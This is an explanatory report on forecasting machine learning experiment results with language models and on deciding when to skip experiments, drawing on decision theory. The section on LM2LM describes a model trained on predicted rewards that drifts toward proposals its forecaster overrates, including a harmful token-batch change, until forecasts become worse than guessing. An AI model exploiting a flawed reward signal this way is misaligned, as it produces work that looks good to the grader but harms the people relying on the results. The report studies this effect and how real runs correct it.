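Wang and colleagues ran a harder test by having the forecaster make predictions in a new setting. They gave it 244 records from four pretraining settings and had it rank 71 changes in a fifth, leaving out any record of those changes or close variants of them. They repeated this with each of the five settings as the new one. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 without records to 0.73 with them. It rose in every setting, though in two the increase was small enough to be chance. All five settings involved pretraining small language models, so the test doesn't show whether records from pretraining help predict results in, say, reinforcement learning.

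Records from other settings can also lead to wrong predictions. Wang and colleagues compared the language model with a simple method that looks up the most similar past changes and predicts a typical result. One proposed change was a variant of the Muon optimizer for a setting called Nanochat. Similar changes had mostly helped in other settings, so the simple method predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte (a form of loss measured per byte of text). But Nanochat's starting model already used Muon, and the change made the loss 0.036 worse. Claude Opus 5, given no records, had predicted it would be 0.035 worse. In new settings, the simple method's average rank correlation was only 0.36.

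Records helped more than extra reasoning. In the first setting in the table, without records, raising Claude Opus 5 from its lowest reasoning effort to its highest increased the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65. With records, the correlation reached 0.89 at the lowest effort. Wang and colleagues also tried 13 language models, and the worst with records (0.64) beat the best without them (0.62). Bansal and colleagues found a larger benefit from reasoning for the strongest models, but they didn't compare it with the benefit of past records. Zhao and colleagues found that similar past runs also improved forecasts of unfinished runs.

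The 320 past results took about 5,700 GPU-hours to produce, based on that setting's average per experiment. Once a company has those records, forecasts are cheap. Predicting 16 results cost about $6, or 5% of the price of one typical experiment.

Wang and colleagues then simulated research over eight rounds. In each round, 16 new changes became available, and the forecaster chose three to run and added their results to its records. The best improvement it found was 15.8% larger when it started with records from the same setting than when it started with none, and 11.6% larger when it started with records from other settings. The advantage may be modest partly because the forecaster that started with no records had gathered 21 results by the last round.

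Forecasting was easier here than in research that keeps moving to new ideas. Within each setting, every change was made to the same baseline, so the forecaster never had to predict how a change would work on top of earlier improvements. The candidates also came from a fixed pool, so nobody was producing ideas designed to get high forecasts.

### Training a model on predicted results

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* describes a system, LM2LM, that does produce such ideas. It uses reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, to propose better ways of training language models. Rewarding the model based on real results would be too expensive, because testing 25,600 proposals at 45 GPU-hours per run would take over a million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million. Instead, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol predicts how much each proposal will help,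 and the prediction determines the reward.

The researchers correct the predictions as training goes on:

1. They run 100 proposals for real and put the results in GPT-6 Sol's prompt.
2. Qwen writes eight proposals for each of 256 research situations. GPT-6 Sol predicts their gains, and training makes Qwen more likely to write proposals like those with above-average rewards.
3. After 16 training steps, the researchers pick 31 of Qwen's current proposals with high predicted gains and run them.
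4. They add the measured gains to the prompt. GPT-6 Sol itself needs no retraining.
5. Training continues with the updated predictions. The researchers run 38 more highly rated proposals after training step 40, and another 31 after step 64.

Training ends at step 96, after 200 real runs. By then GPT-6 Sol has predicted the results of about 24,600 proposals, or roughly 120 for each real run.

To test the corrections, the researchers trained a second copy of Qwen whose forecaster kept only the first 100 records. They extended training of both copies to 128 steps and gave LM2LM a fourth round of corrections, bringing its total to 236 real runs. At several points, they ran four proposals from each copy in each of 60 new research situations and checked how often the forecaster had ranked a pair correctly. Pairwise accuracy with fixed records fell from 72% at step 16 to 37% at step 128, compared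 with 61% at step 128 with corrections.

An accuracy of 37% is worse than guessing, so higher forecasts had become a sign of worse proposals. Training had moved Qwen toward the kinds of proposal that the forecaster overestimated.

By then the two copies were writing different proposals, so one set might have been harder to judge. To check, the researchers had GPT-6 Sol score the same LM2LM proposals with the original records and again with the updated ones. At step 128, it was right on 44% of pairs with the original records and 61% with the updated ones, so the new results accounted for the difference.

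One bad idea, changing how many tokens NanoChat models process before each update, shows how the error grows. The original records contained nothing about this change. GPT-6 Sol predicted a reward of 0.7 to 1.25 for it, but its real value on the same scale was about −1.46. With fixed records, the share of Qwen's NanoChat proposals that included the change rose from about 30% to 79% by step 64. LM2LM tested seven such proposals in its first correction, and five made the model worse. The predicted reward then fell to −1.66, and by step 64 only 8% of NanoChat proposals included the change.

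The choice of runs also mattered. When the researchers tested randomly chosen proposals instead of highly rated ones, the average gain after training fell from 0.017 to 0.011 bits per byte, with the same number of real runs. One randomly chosen change to the attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates words to one another, helped the model it was tested on. GPT-6 Sol generalized too far from this result and began to rate the change highly. The change grew to 53% of the proposals for new tasks in the OLMo family, where it made models worse on average.

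LM2LM's proposals reduced the loss of standard language models by 1.28% on average, compared with 0.47% for proposals written by GPT-6 Sol itself. Most of this advantage came from one model family, Qwen3. Without it, LM2LM's average gain falls from 0.017 to 0.004 bits per byte, which is still higher than any other method's. Researchers would still have to test each LM2LM proposal before adopting it, because 39% of them made the model worse.

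The proposals also had to stay within a set of permitted changes built from a library of known techniques. The study therefore covers a proposer shifting toward different combinations and settings of those techniques, but not the invention of a new kind of technique. To test an unfamiliar model family, the researchers left Qwen3 out of both the training and the records. LM2LM's proposals still improved Qwen3 models by 0.054 bits per byte, compared with 0.022 for the best alternative, though this test covered only 12 research situations.

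A second system supports the case for running real experiments regularly. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) trained two small research agents on past machine learning competitions. They used predicted scores for most attempts and real scores for about 10%. The table gives each agent's average leaderboard percentile in competitions it had not trained on.

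| Source of the rewards | 4-billion-parameter agent | 9-billion-parameter agent |
|---|---|---|
| Real runs only | 15.2 | 18.8 |
| Predictions only | 12.9 | 16.1 |
| Predictions and some real runs, uncorrected | 13.5 | 16.8 |
| Predictions corrected with the real runs | 16.4 | 21.6 |

The corrected version used less than a third as much computing as training on real runs alone. The gain came from using real scores to learn how predictions differed from results, since just mixing them in helped little. Yang and colleagues fit a curve that converts predicted scores into real ones, and they give real scores more weight when the predictions are far off. They prove that a persistent bias in the predictions limits how good the agent can become, however long it trains.

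This curve never falls, so it cannot reverse the forecaster's ranking of two attempts at the same task. It can correct a forecaster that is generally too optimistic, but not one that ranks the worse attempt higher. Adding new results to the forecaster's prompt can change the ranking, as it did for the NanoChat proposals.

### Several skipped results in a row

In both systems, real runs corrected the forecasts before training had gone far. A researcher who skips several experiments in a row gets no such correction. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the direction of 82% of changes correctly in Bansal and colleagues' test. If each forecast has that chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that five in a row are all right is

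0.82⁵ ≈ 0.37.

To raise this to 90%, each forecast would need to be right about 98% of the time.

Errors may not be independent, because one mistaken belief can make several forecasts wrong. If each forecast in a chain of five has an 82% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right could be anywhere from 10%, if no two errors ever occur in the same chain, to 82%, if all five forecasts always fail together. Shared causes make an error-free chain more likely, but a chain with any errors will probably contain several.

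Accuracy may also fall along the chain, because each skipped experiment takes the work further from anything the researcher has measured. If accuracy dropped by three percentage points at each step, from 82% on the first forecast to 70% on the fifth, the chance of all five being correct would be 25%.

The same arithmetic can apply within a single decision. Lee and colleagues consider a knockout tournament in which a forecaster compares programs two at a time. With 16 programs, the best one must win four rounds. If it has a 79% chance of winning each round, it wins the tournament only about 40% of the time.

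A wrong choice does more harm when later work depends on it. For example, choosing the wrong optimizer can waste all the work of tuning its step size afterward, while little is lost by picking the worse of two nearly equal settings.

If a researcher adopts five changes without testing them, one real run of the combined model can reveal a problem if it scores lower than expected. If only one change causes the problem and the changes don't affect each other, the researcher can find it in at most three more runs by repeatedly testing half of the remaining suspects. This takes fewer runs than testing all five changes separately, unless problems are common.

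A wrongly rejected idea is much harder to notice, because no later run includes it. Ko and colleagues' agent checked every program it predicted would be a new best, but it never ran programs it predicted would exceed the time limit. If one of those programs would have finished in time and scored well, nobody would have found out.

Research agents can sometimes skip a long series of runs with little loss in score. Lee and colleagues trained a forecaster, ForeCritic, on 5,000 pairs of programs with known results, then had two research agents use its predictions instead of running programs until the final submission. The agents worked 4.4 and 7.5 times as fast, and their average scores fell by less than 0.01. With a different forecaster that was right on only 56% of pairs, both agents' scores fell by more than 0.1. The test covered only ten tasks with one attempt each, and the averages combine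 different scoring scales, including some on which lower is better.

The agents could succeed even if some forecasts were wrong, because a later program could still replace a poor choice. ForeCritic was right on 79.4% of pairs in its main accuracy test, but all of the tasks in that test, and many of the programs, had appeared in its training data. On 501 pairs in which both programs were new, its accuracy was 71.5%. The drop may partly be because these pairs were harder, since the untrained version of the model also did worse on them.

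Relying only on ForeCritic's most confident forecasts could make short chains of forecasts safer. ForeCritic was right on 95.2% of the 38% of pairs it was most confident about. If errors were independent, five such forecasts in a row would all be right 78% of the time.

### Experience, reasoning and the need for new runs

These results only partly support the expectation that better thinking will replace most experiments. Past results helped today's forecasters far more than extra reasoning did. Lee and colleagues also prove that a forecaster that runs no experiments cannot beat the best decision the available information supports, however long it reasons. The proof doesn't establish how close today's models are to that limit. A much better reasoner might learn more from the same records, as Yudkowsky argues, and so need fewer new experiments.

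LM2LM's forecaster became worse than guessing when it received no new results, but 200 real runs were enough to support about 24,600 predictions. No team would have run most of those proposals, so these figures don't mean that LM2LM skipped more than 99% of the experiments in a normal research project. A fairer comparison is with GPT-6 Sol writing proposals directly after being given 300 real results. LM2LM's proposals were better on average, and it used a third fewer real runs.

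The middle view fits both systems best, because forecasts reduced the number of real runs but were kept useful by the runs that remained. The time saved could be larger than one would expect from the number of runs, because the runs within each of LM2LM's batches don't depend on one another. A team with enough chips could do each batch all at once and wait for only four rounds of experiments: the initial 100 runs and the three sets of corrections.

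## When to skip an experiment: the value of information

An uncertain forecast can justify skipping an experiment if the expected loss from acting on it is smaller than the expense and delay of running the experiment. Decision theorists make this comparison by calculating the value of information, the expected gain from deciding after seeing a result rather than before. *The Value of Information in War* credits the theory to Ronald Howard of Stanford, who published it in 1966. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer of Harvard had worked out much of the mathematics a few years earlier.

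### One idea and one test

The value of information is

V = E[max_a E(U_a | r)] − max_a E(U_a).

Here a is a choice, such as adopting or rejecting an idea, U_a is the payoff from that choice, and r is the experiment's result. The first term is the payoff researchers can expect if they see the result and then make the best choice, and the second is the highest payoff they can expect without seeing it. V is never negative, because researchers can ignore a result, and it is zero if no possible result would change their choice.

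Suppose the experiment costs c to run and takes t days, and each day of delay costs w. The researcher should run it only if

V > c + wt.

Fast AI researchers lose more work with each day of waiting, so w is higher for them and they should skip more experiments.

For example, suppose a test costs 100, including the delay. Adopting a good idea gains 1,000, adopting a bad one loses 400, and rejecting an idea is worth nothing. If the idea has probability p of being good, adopting it without a test is worth 1,000p − 400(1 − p) on average. This is positive when p is above 0.29, so a researcher who skips the test should adopt the idea if p is above 0.29 and reject it if p is below.

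A perfect test is valuable because it prevents mistakes. When p is below 0.29, the mistake would be to reject a good idea, so the test is worth 1,000p. When p is above 0.29, the mistake would be to adopt a bad idea, so the test is worth 400(1 − p). The test's value is always the smaller of these two amounts.

| Chance the idea is good | Best choice without a test | Value of a perfect test | Run it at a cost of 100? |
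|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Reject | 50 | No |
| 20% | Reject | 200 | Yes |
| 29% | Either | 286 | Yes |
| 50% | Adopt | 200 | Yes |
| 70% | Adopt | 120 | Yes |
| 90% | Adopt | 40 | No |

The researcher should therefore run the test only if p is between 0.10 and 0.75. Doval (2017) derives the general form of both limits in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*. If a longer delay raised the total cost to 200, the range would shrink to between 0.20 and 0.50. If the cost rose above 286, the researcher should not run the test at any value of p.

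The confidence needed to skip an experiment depends on the stakes. Here a 76% chance of success is enough to adopt the idea untested. If later work depended on the idea and adopting a bad one would lose 4,000, the chance would have to be at least 97.5%.

### Overconfident forecasts and noisy tests

The calculation can give the wrong answer if p is wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives an idea a 95% chance of being good, when such ideas are good only 70% of the time. The test seems to be worth only 0.05 × 400 = 20, so the researcher skips it and adopts the idea. This saves 100, but the expected loss from adopting the idea untested is 0.3 × 400 = 120. In Igoe and colleagues' biology test, Claude Opus 5's stated probabilities were off by about as much, an average of 24 percentage points.

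In this example, overconfidence that an idea is bad does more harm than overconfidence that it is good. If the forecaster gives an idea a 5% chance when the true chance is 30%, the researcher rejects it without a test and gives up an expected 300 to save 100. Stating 95% when the truth is 80% does no harm, because the researcher should skip the test at either figure.

Real experiments are also noisy. Suppose the test gives the right answer with probability a, whether the idea is good or bad. A researcher who follows it can expect

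1,000ap − 400(1 − a)(1 − p).

Subtracting what the researcher could expect without the test gives its value.

| Accuracy of the test | Most it can be worth | Worth running at a cost of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 286 | p from 0.10 to 0.75 |
| 90% | 229 | p from 0.15 to 0.57 |
| 80% | 171 | p from 0.20 to 0.42 |
| 70% | 114 | p from 0.27 to 0.31 |
| 60% | 57 | Never |

Noise therefore strengthens the case for skipping. When two versions differ by one standard deviation of the noise, a single run of each picks the better one only 76% of the time, so many ordinary comparisons belong near the bottom of this table. Repeating a test makes the result more reliable, but not always by enough to justify the cost. The majority result of three tests that are each 80% accurate is right about 90% of the time, but the three tests cost 300 and can never be worth more than about 226.

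A noisy test can be worth nothing by itself and still be useful as one of several. If p is 0.7, a bad result from a test that is right 80% of the time lowers the chance that the idea is good to 37%. The researcher should still adopt the idea, so the test can't change the decision and is worth nothing. But two bad results lower the chance to 13%, which is low enough to reject the idea, and the two tests together are worth about 49. If each costs 20, the researcher should plan to run both.

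### Choosing among many experiments

Researchers usually have many candidate experiments, and each result affects whether the others are still worth running. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves a version of this problem in which the candidates are closed boxes. Opening a box takes time and money and reveals a reward. The searcher opens boxes one at a time and keeps only the best reward.

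Weitzman gives each box a reservation price, z. This is the reward a searcher would need to have in hand already to be indifferent between opening the box and stopping. If opening takes no time, z satisfies

c = E[max(x − z, 0)],

where c is the cost of opening the box and x is the unknown reward. The searcher always opens the box with the highest reservation price next, and stops once the best reward so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

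In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 and is equally likely to save 100 or 55. Omega costs 20, with a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. Without delays, the company should try omega first, because omega's reservation price is 140 and alpha's is 70. This is true even though alpha's average saving is 77.5 and omega's is only 48. If omega succeeds, the company doesn't need to develop alpha.

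Delays make the choice much closer. Alpha takes one period to develop and omega takes two, and money loses value at 10% per period. If β is the present value of 1 received after the delay, the formula becomes

c = β·E[max(x − z, 0)] − (1 − β)z.

The reservation prices fall to 55.8 for alpha and 58.0 for omega. Starting with omega is worth 56.3 on average, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. If omega took three periods instead of two, its reservation price would fall to about 40, and alpha should come first. Weitzman's model doesn't allow a searcher to open two boxes at once, but by the same arithmetic, developing both technologies in parallel is worth 55.9, almost as much as the best sequence.

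The reservation price z depends only on rewards above z, so a box's worst outcomes don't affect when to open it. An idea with a small chance of a very large gain should therefore often be tried first. *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* (2023) describes a case in which a searcher who opens the better-looking box first would then open the riskier one regardless of what the first contained. Opening the riskier box first may let the searcher skip the other.

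Weitzman's searcher must open a box before keeping its reward, but a researcher can adopt an idea without testing it. Doval lets the searcher take an unopened box and shows that this can change which box to open first. In one example, a student can visit schools before choosing one, and each visit costs 0.25. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and school B is worth 0 or 3 with equal chances. Under Weitzman's rule, the student visits A first. If the student can enroll without a visit, it is better to visit B first and choose A unseen if B is worth 0. This plan yields 2.63 on average, compared with 2.56 for starting with A. When Doval adds a third school, the best order for visiting A and B depends on what the student finds at the third school. A researcher who can adopt untested ideas therefore can't always rank the tests once and follow that order.

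The knowledge gradient is a simpler rule that researchers can recalculate after every result. *Optimal Learning for Stochastic Optimization with Nonlinear Parametric Belief Models* (2016) describes it as choosing the measurement that maximizes the value of information from a single experiment. For each candidate, the researcher calculates how much one more measurement would raise the estimated value of whichever candidate then looks best.

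Suppose the best idea so far has an estimated gain of 1.0. A second idea has an estimate of 0.8, and testing it would change that estimate to 1.4 or 0.2 with equal probability. After the test, the best estimate would be either 1.4 or 1.0, which averages 1.2, so the test is worth 0.2. A third idea has an estimate of 0.95, and testing it would change that estimate by at most 0.03. Its estimate would stay below 1.0, so testing it is worth nothing, even though it has a higher estimate than the second idea.

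The method looks only one experiment ahead, so it would reject both of the noisy tests that were worth running together. However, it can use a result to learn about related ideas. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016) explains how to include correlations between candidates, so that measuring one also updates the estimates of the others. For example, if two proposals use the same optimizer, testing one also gives some information about the other.

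Weitzman's searcher needs only one of several alternatives to succeed. Many projects need every part to work, so researchers save time by finding a failure early. Steinhardt's *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* recommends doing the parts in order of how informative they are per unit of time. In one of its examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and a hard one takes four hours and has a 40% chance. If the easy task comes first, there is a 10% chance that it fails and saves the four hours, an average saving of 24 minutes. If the hard task comes first, there is a 60% chance that it fails and saves 30 minutes, an average of 18, so the easy task should come first.

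That calculation assumes that a failure shows up only at the end of a task. If it is equally likely to show up at any moment, Steinhardt compares failure rates instead:

λ = −ln(p)/t,

where p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes. The easy task has a rate of 0.0035 per minute and the hard one 0.0038, so the hard task should narrowly come first. His figures are invented, and he says researchers can't estimate such chances precisely. He finds it more useful to look for a cheap check on each part before completing any of them, such as examining a few thousand examples before preparing a whole dataset.

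Steinhardt also warns against concluding too much from one failed experiment, because it may cover only a tiny share of the ways to carry out an approach. The failure is then very noisy evidence about the approach, and researchers need to know why the experiment failed before they skip related ones.

### Why rare large gains favor many cheap tests

An A/B test shows two versions of a product to different users and compares the results. With a fixed budget, researchers can test a few ideas precisely or many ideas roughly. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) shows that the better choice depends on how often ideas produce very large gains.

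Say a company has the budget for either 10 precise tests, with a typical error of 1 unit, or 1,000 rough tests, with a typical error of 10. Suppose first that every idea gains or loses exactly 1 unit, and three in four lose. A rough test almost never gives enough evidence to adopt an idea, so all 1,000 together yield almost no gain. The 10 precise tests yield a total gain of about 1.2 units on average. Now suppose that one idea in 100 gains 100 units and the rest lose 1. A rough test easily detects a gain of 100, so 1,000 of them find about 10 such ideas, for a total gain of roughly 1,000 units. The 10 precise tests usually find none, and their total gain averages about 10 units.

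Azevedo and colleagues prove that the choice between a few large tests and many small ones depends on whether the average cube of an idea's effect is finite. If it is finite, a very small test is nearly worthless and a few large tests are best. If it is infinite, large effects are common enough that many small tests are best. Their data came from about 1,505 experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, with an average of about 20 million users per test. The distribution of effects had extremely fat tails, so very large effects were much more common than under a bell curve. In the tail, an effect twice as large was only about two to four times as rare.

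According to the marketing newsletter *The inequality of A/B testing*, the published version of the paper reports that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of Bing's historical gains, and that testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would have raised productivity by 17.05%. Employees had underestimated one new way of displaying headlines until a test showed that it increased Bing's revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States.

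Bing's staff already evaluate ideas beforehand and test only some of them. Azevedo and colleagues estimate that dropping this filter would allow 20% more experiments and produce a 17% gain, which is direct evidence against skipping tests on the basis of weak predictions. However, the estimated gain assumes that the additional ideas would be as good as those Bing already tests. If the filter mostly removes bad ideas, the gain would be smaller.

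Websites also differ from AI research in that Bing can run many tests at once, and a small test of a new headline measures the same thing as a large one, whereas a small training run can mislead researchers about a large one. But fat tails occur outside Bing too. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) reports them at Facebook and eBay, and most of the changes in Bansal and colleagues' machine learning test had almost no effect while a few had very large ones. Successive halving suits this pattern because it gives many ideas a short trial. A forecaster used as a filter suits it less well if it underestimates the largest gains, as the models in Bansal and colleagues' test did.

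### MLE-World's confidence gate

Ko and colleagues built MLE-World, a 4-billion-parameter model that predicts what a program would print and includes a rule for skipping experiments. In October 2026, they reported that its predictions matched the real output for 77.9% of 1,700 programs left out of training, compared with 41.1% for a much larger DeepSeek model that had not trained on the logs used to train MLE-World.

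The predictor first predicts how the program will end, choosing between a clean finish and 81 kinds of error. The research agent takes the probability the predictor gives to that choice as its confidence, and compares it with a threshold when deciding whether to run the program.

The threshold should depend on the cost of a run. If acting on a wrong prediction costs L and a run costs c, running is worthwhile when (1 − p)L > c, which means when the confidence p is below

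1 − c/L.

With L = 400 and c = 100, this gives the upper limit of 0.75 from the worked example. The threshold should be higher for predicted failures than for predicted successes, because programs that fail usually crash within seconds and use little compute, while programs that succeed have to train to completion. Ko and colleagues followed this reasoning and set the threshold at 0.50 for predicted successes and at 0.56 or 0.83 for predicted failures, depending on how the agent searched. They chose these values by trying several in three-hour trials, not by estimating L.

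The agent runs every program with a new best predicted score, regardless of the threshold. This is also a safeguard, because the highest predictions tend to be too high.

Ko and colleagues tested the gate with five search methods, giving each attempt 12 hours. The gate cut the time agents spent running programs from 7.8–8.9 hours to 4.8–6.2 hours, a reduction of 30% to 40%. The agents' average leaderboard percentile changed by −0.9 to +4.7 points, and for three of the five methods the change was within about one standard error.

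Some of the saving might come from running fewer programs, regardless of which ones are skipped, so Ko and colleagues compared the confidence gate with one that skipped programs at random. In eight-hour attempts with one search method, the confidence gate used 19% less running time than the random gate and reached a similar final percentile. The confidence score is therefore useful, but skipping programs at random would also have saved time.

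The confidence score also covers only how a program will end, not its validation score. Score predictions were more accurate at high confidence, but a prediction counted as accurate if it was within 5% of the real score. By that standard, 78.1% were accurate, compared with 55.2% for a rule that used the typical score for each task. Many real improvements are smaller than 5%, so the gate is better suited to avoiding pointless runs than to choosing between two good programs.

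On three tasks left out of its training, the model's output matched the real output only 53.3% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the DeepSeek model. If the predictor's confidence falls along with its accuracy, the gate will run more programs on new tasks. If its confidence stays high, the agent will act on many wrong predictions. Programs that exceeded the time limit were hard to predict even on familiar tasks, with 46% of outputs matching. When the predictor misses one of these, the agent waits for the full time limit.

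### What the simple rule leaves out

The rule for a single test counts only the test's value for the decision it was designed to inform. At a 90% chance of success, the test in the worked example is worth 40 and costs 100, so the researcher skips it. But if the result would also improve three later decisions by 25 each, the test is worth 115 and the researcher should run it. Weitzman thought it plausible that, other things being equal, searchers should first open boxes whose contents reveal something about the others, but he found no simple rule for this.

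The knowledge gradient can include such effects only if researchers have already described how the ideas are related. No calculation of this kind includes a finding like emergent misalignment, which answered a question hardly anyone had asked. Evidence from science in general suggests that exploration is very valuable. *Exploit or Explore?* used simulations to estimate that the output and citations of a group of scientific labs would have been substantially lower if the labs had never explored. The comparison is with no exploration at all, so it doesn't show how much exploration is best.

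Ko and colleagues tried to make an agent explore more by adding a bonus to the predicted scores of programs whose outcomes were uncertain. The average percentile was 45.4 with the bonus and 38.6 when the agent picked the program with the highest prediction. The bonus lets the agent run some programs that the predictor underrates.

The rule also leaves out the value of results for improving later forecasts. Forecasts can become worse than guessing when nobody corrects them with new results, so some experiments are worth running even when they won't affect any immediate decision. Researchers who run only the experiments whose results they are unsure of never find out how often their confident predictions are wrong.

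Researchers can guard against this by running a random sample of the experiments they would otherwise skip. Suppose a forecaster claims to be 95% sure of each of 1,000 predictions, and a researcher checks 20 of them at random. If the claim is true, there is about a 98% chance that at least 17 of the 20 are right. If the forecaster is right only 70% of the time, there is about an 89% chance that 16 or fewer are right, so 20 checks can usually expose the overconfident forecaster from the earlier example. If the forecaster is reliable, the researcher gives up only 2% of the savings.

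Random checks are a less efficient way to improve a forecaster that ranks ideas. In LM2LM, the system that trained a model on predicted results, real runs of the top-rated proposals worked better. But such runs can't reveal a good idea that the forecaster rates as bad, so a team that skips many experiments needs both random checks and runs of top-rated proposals.
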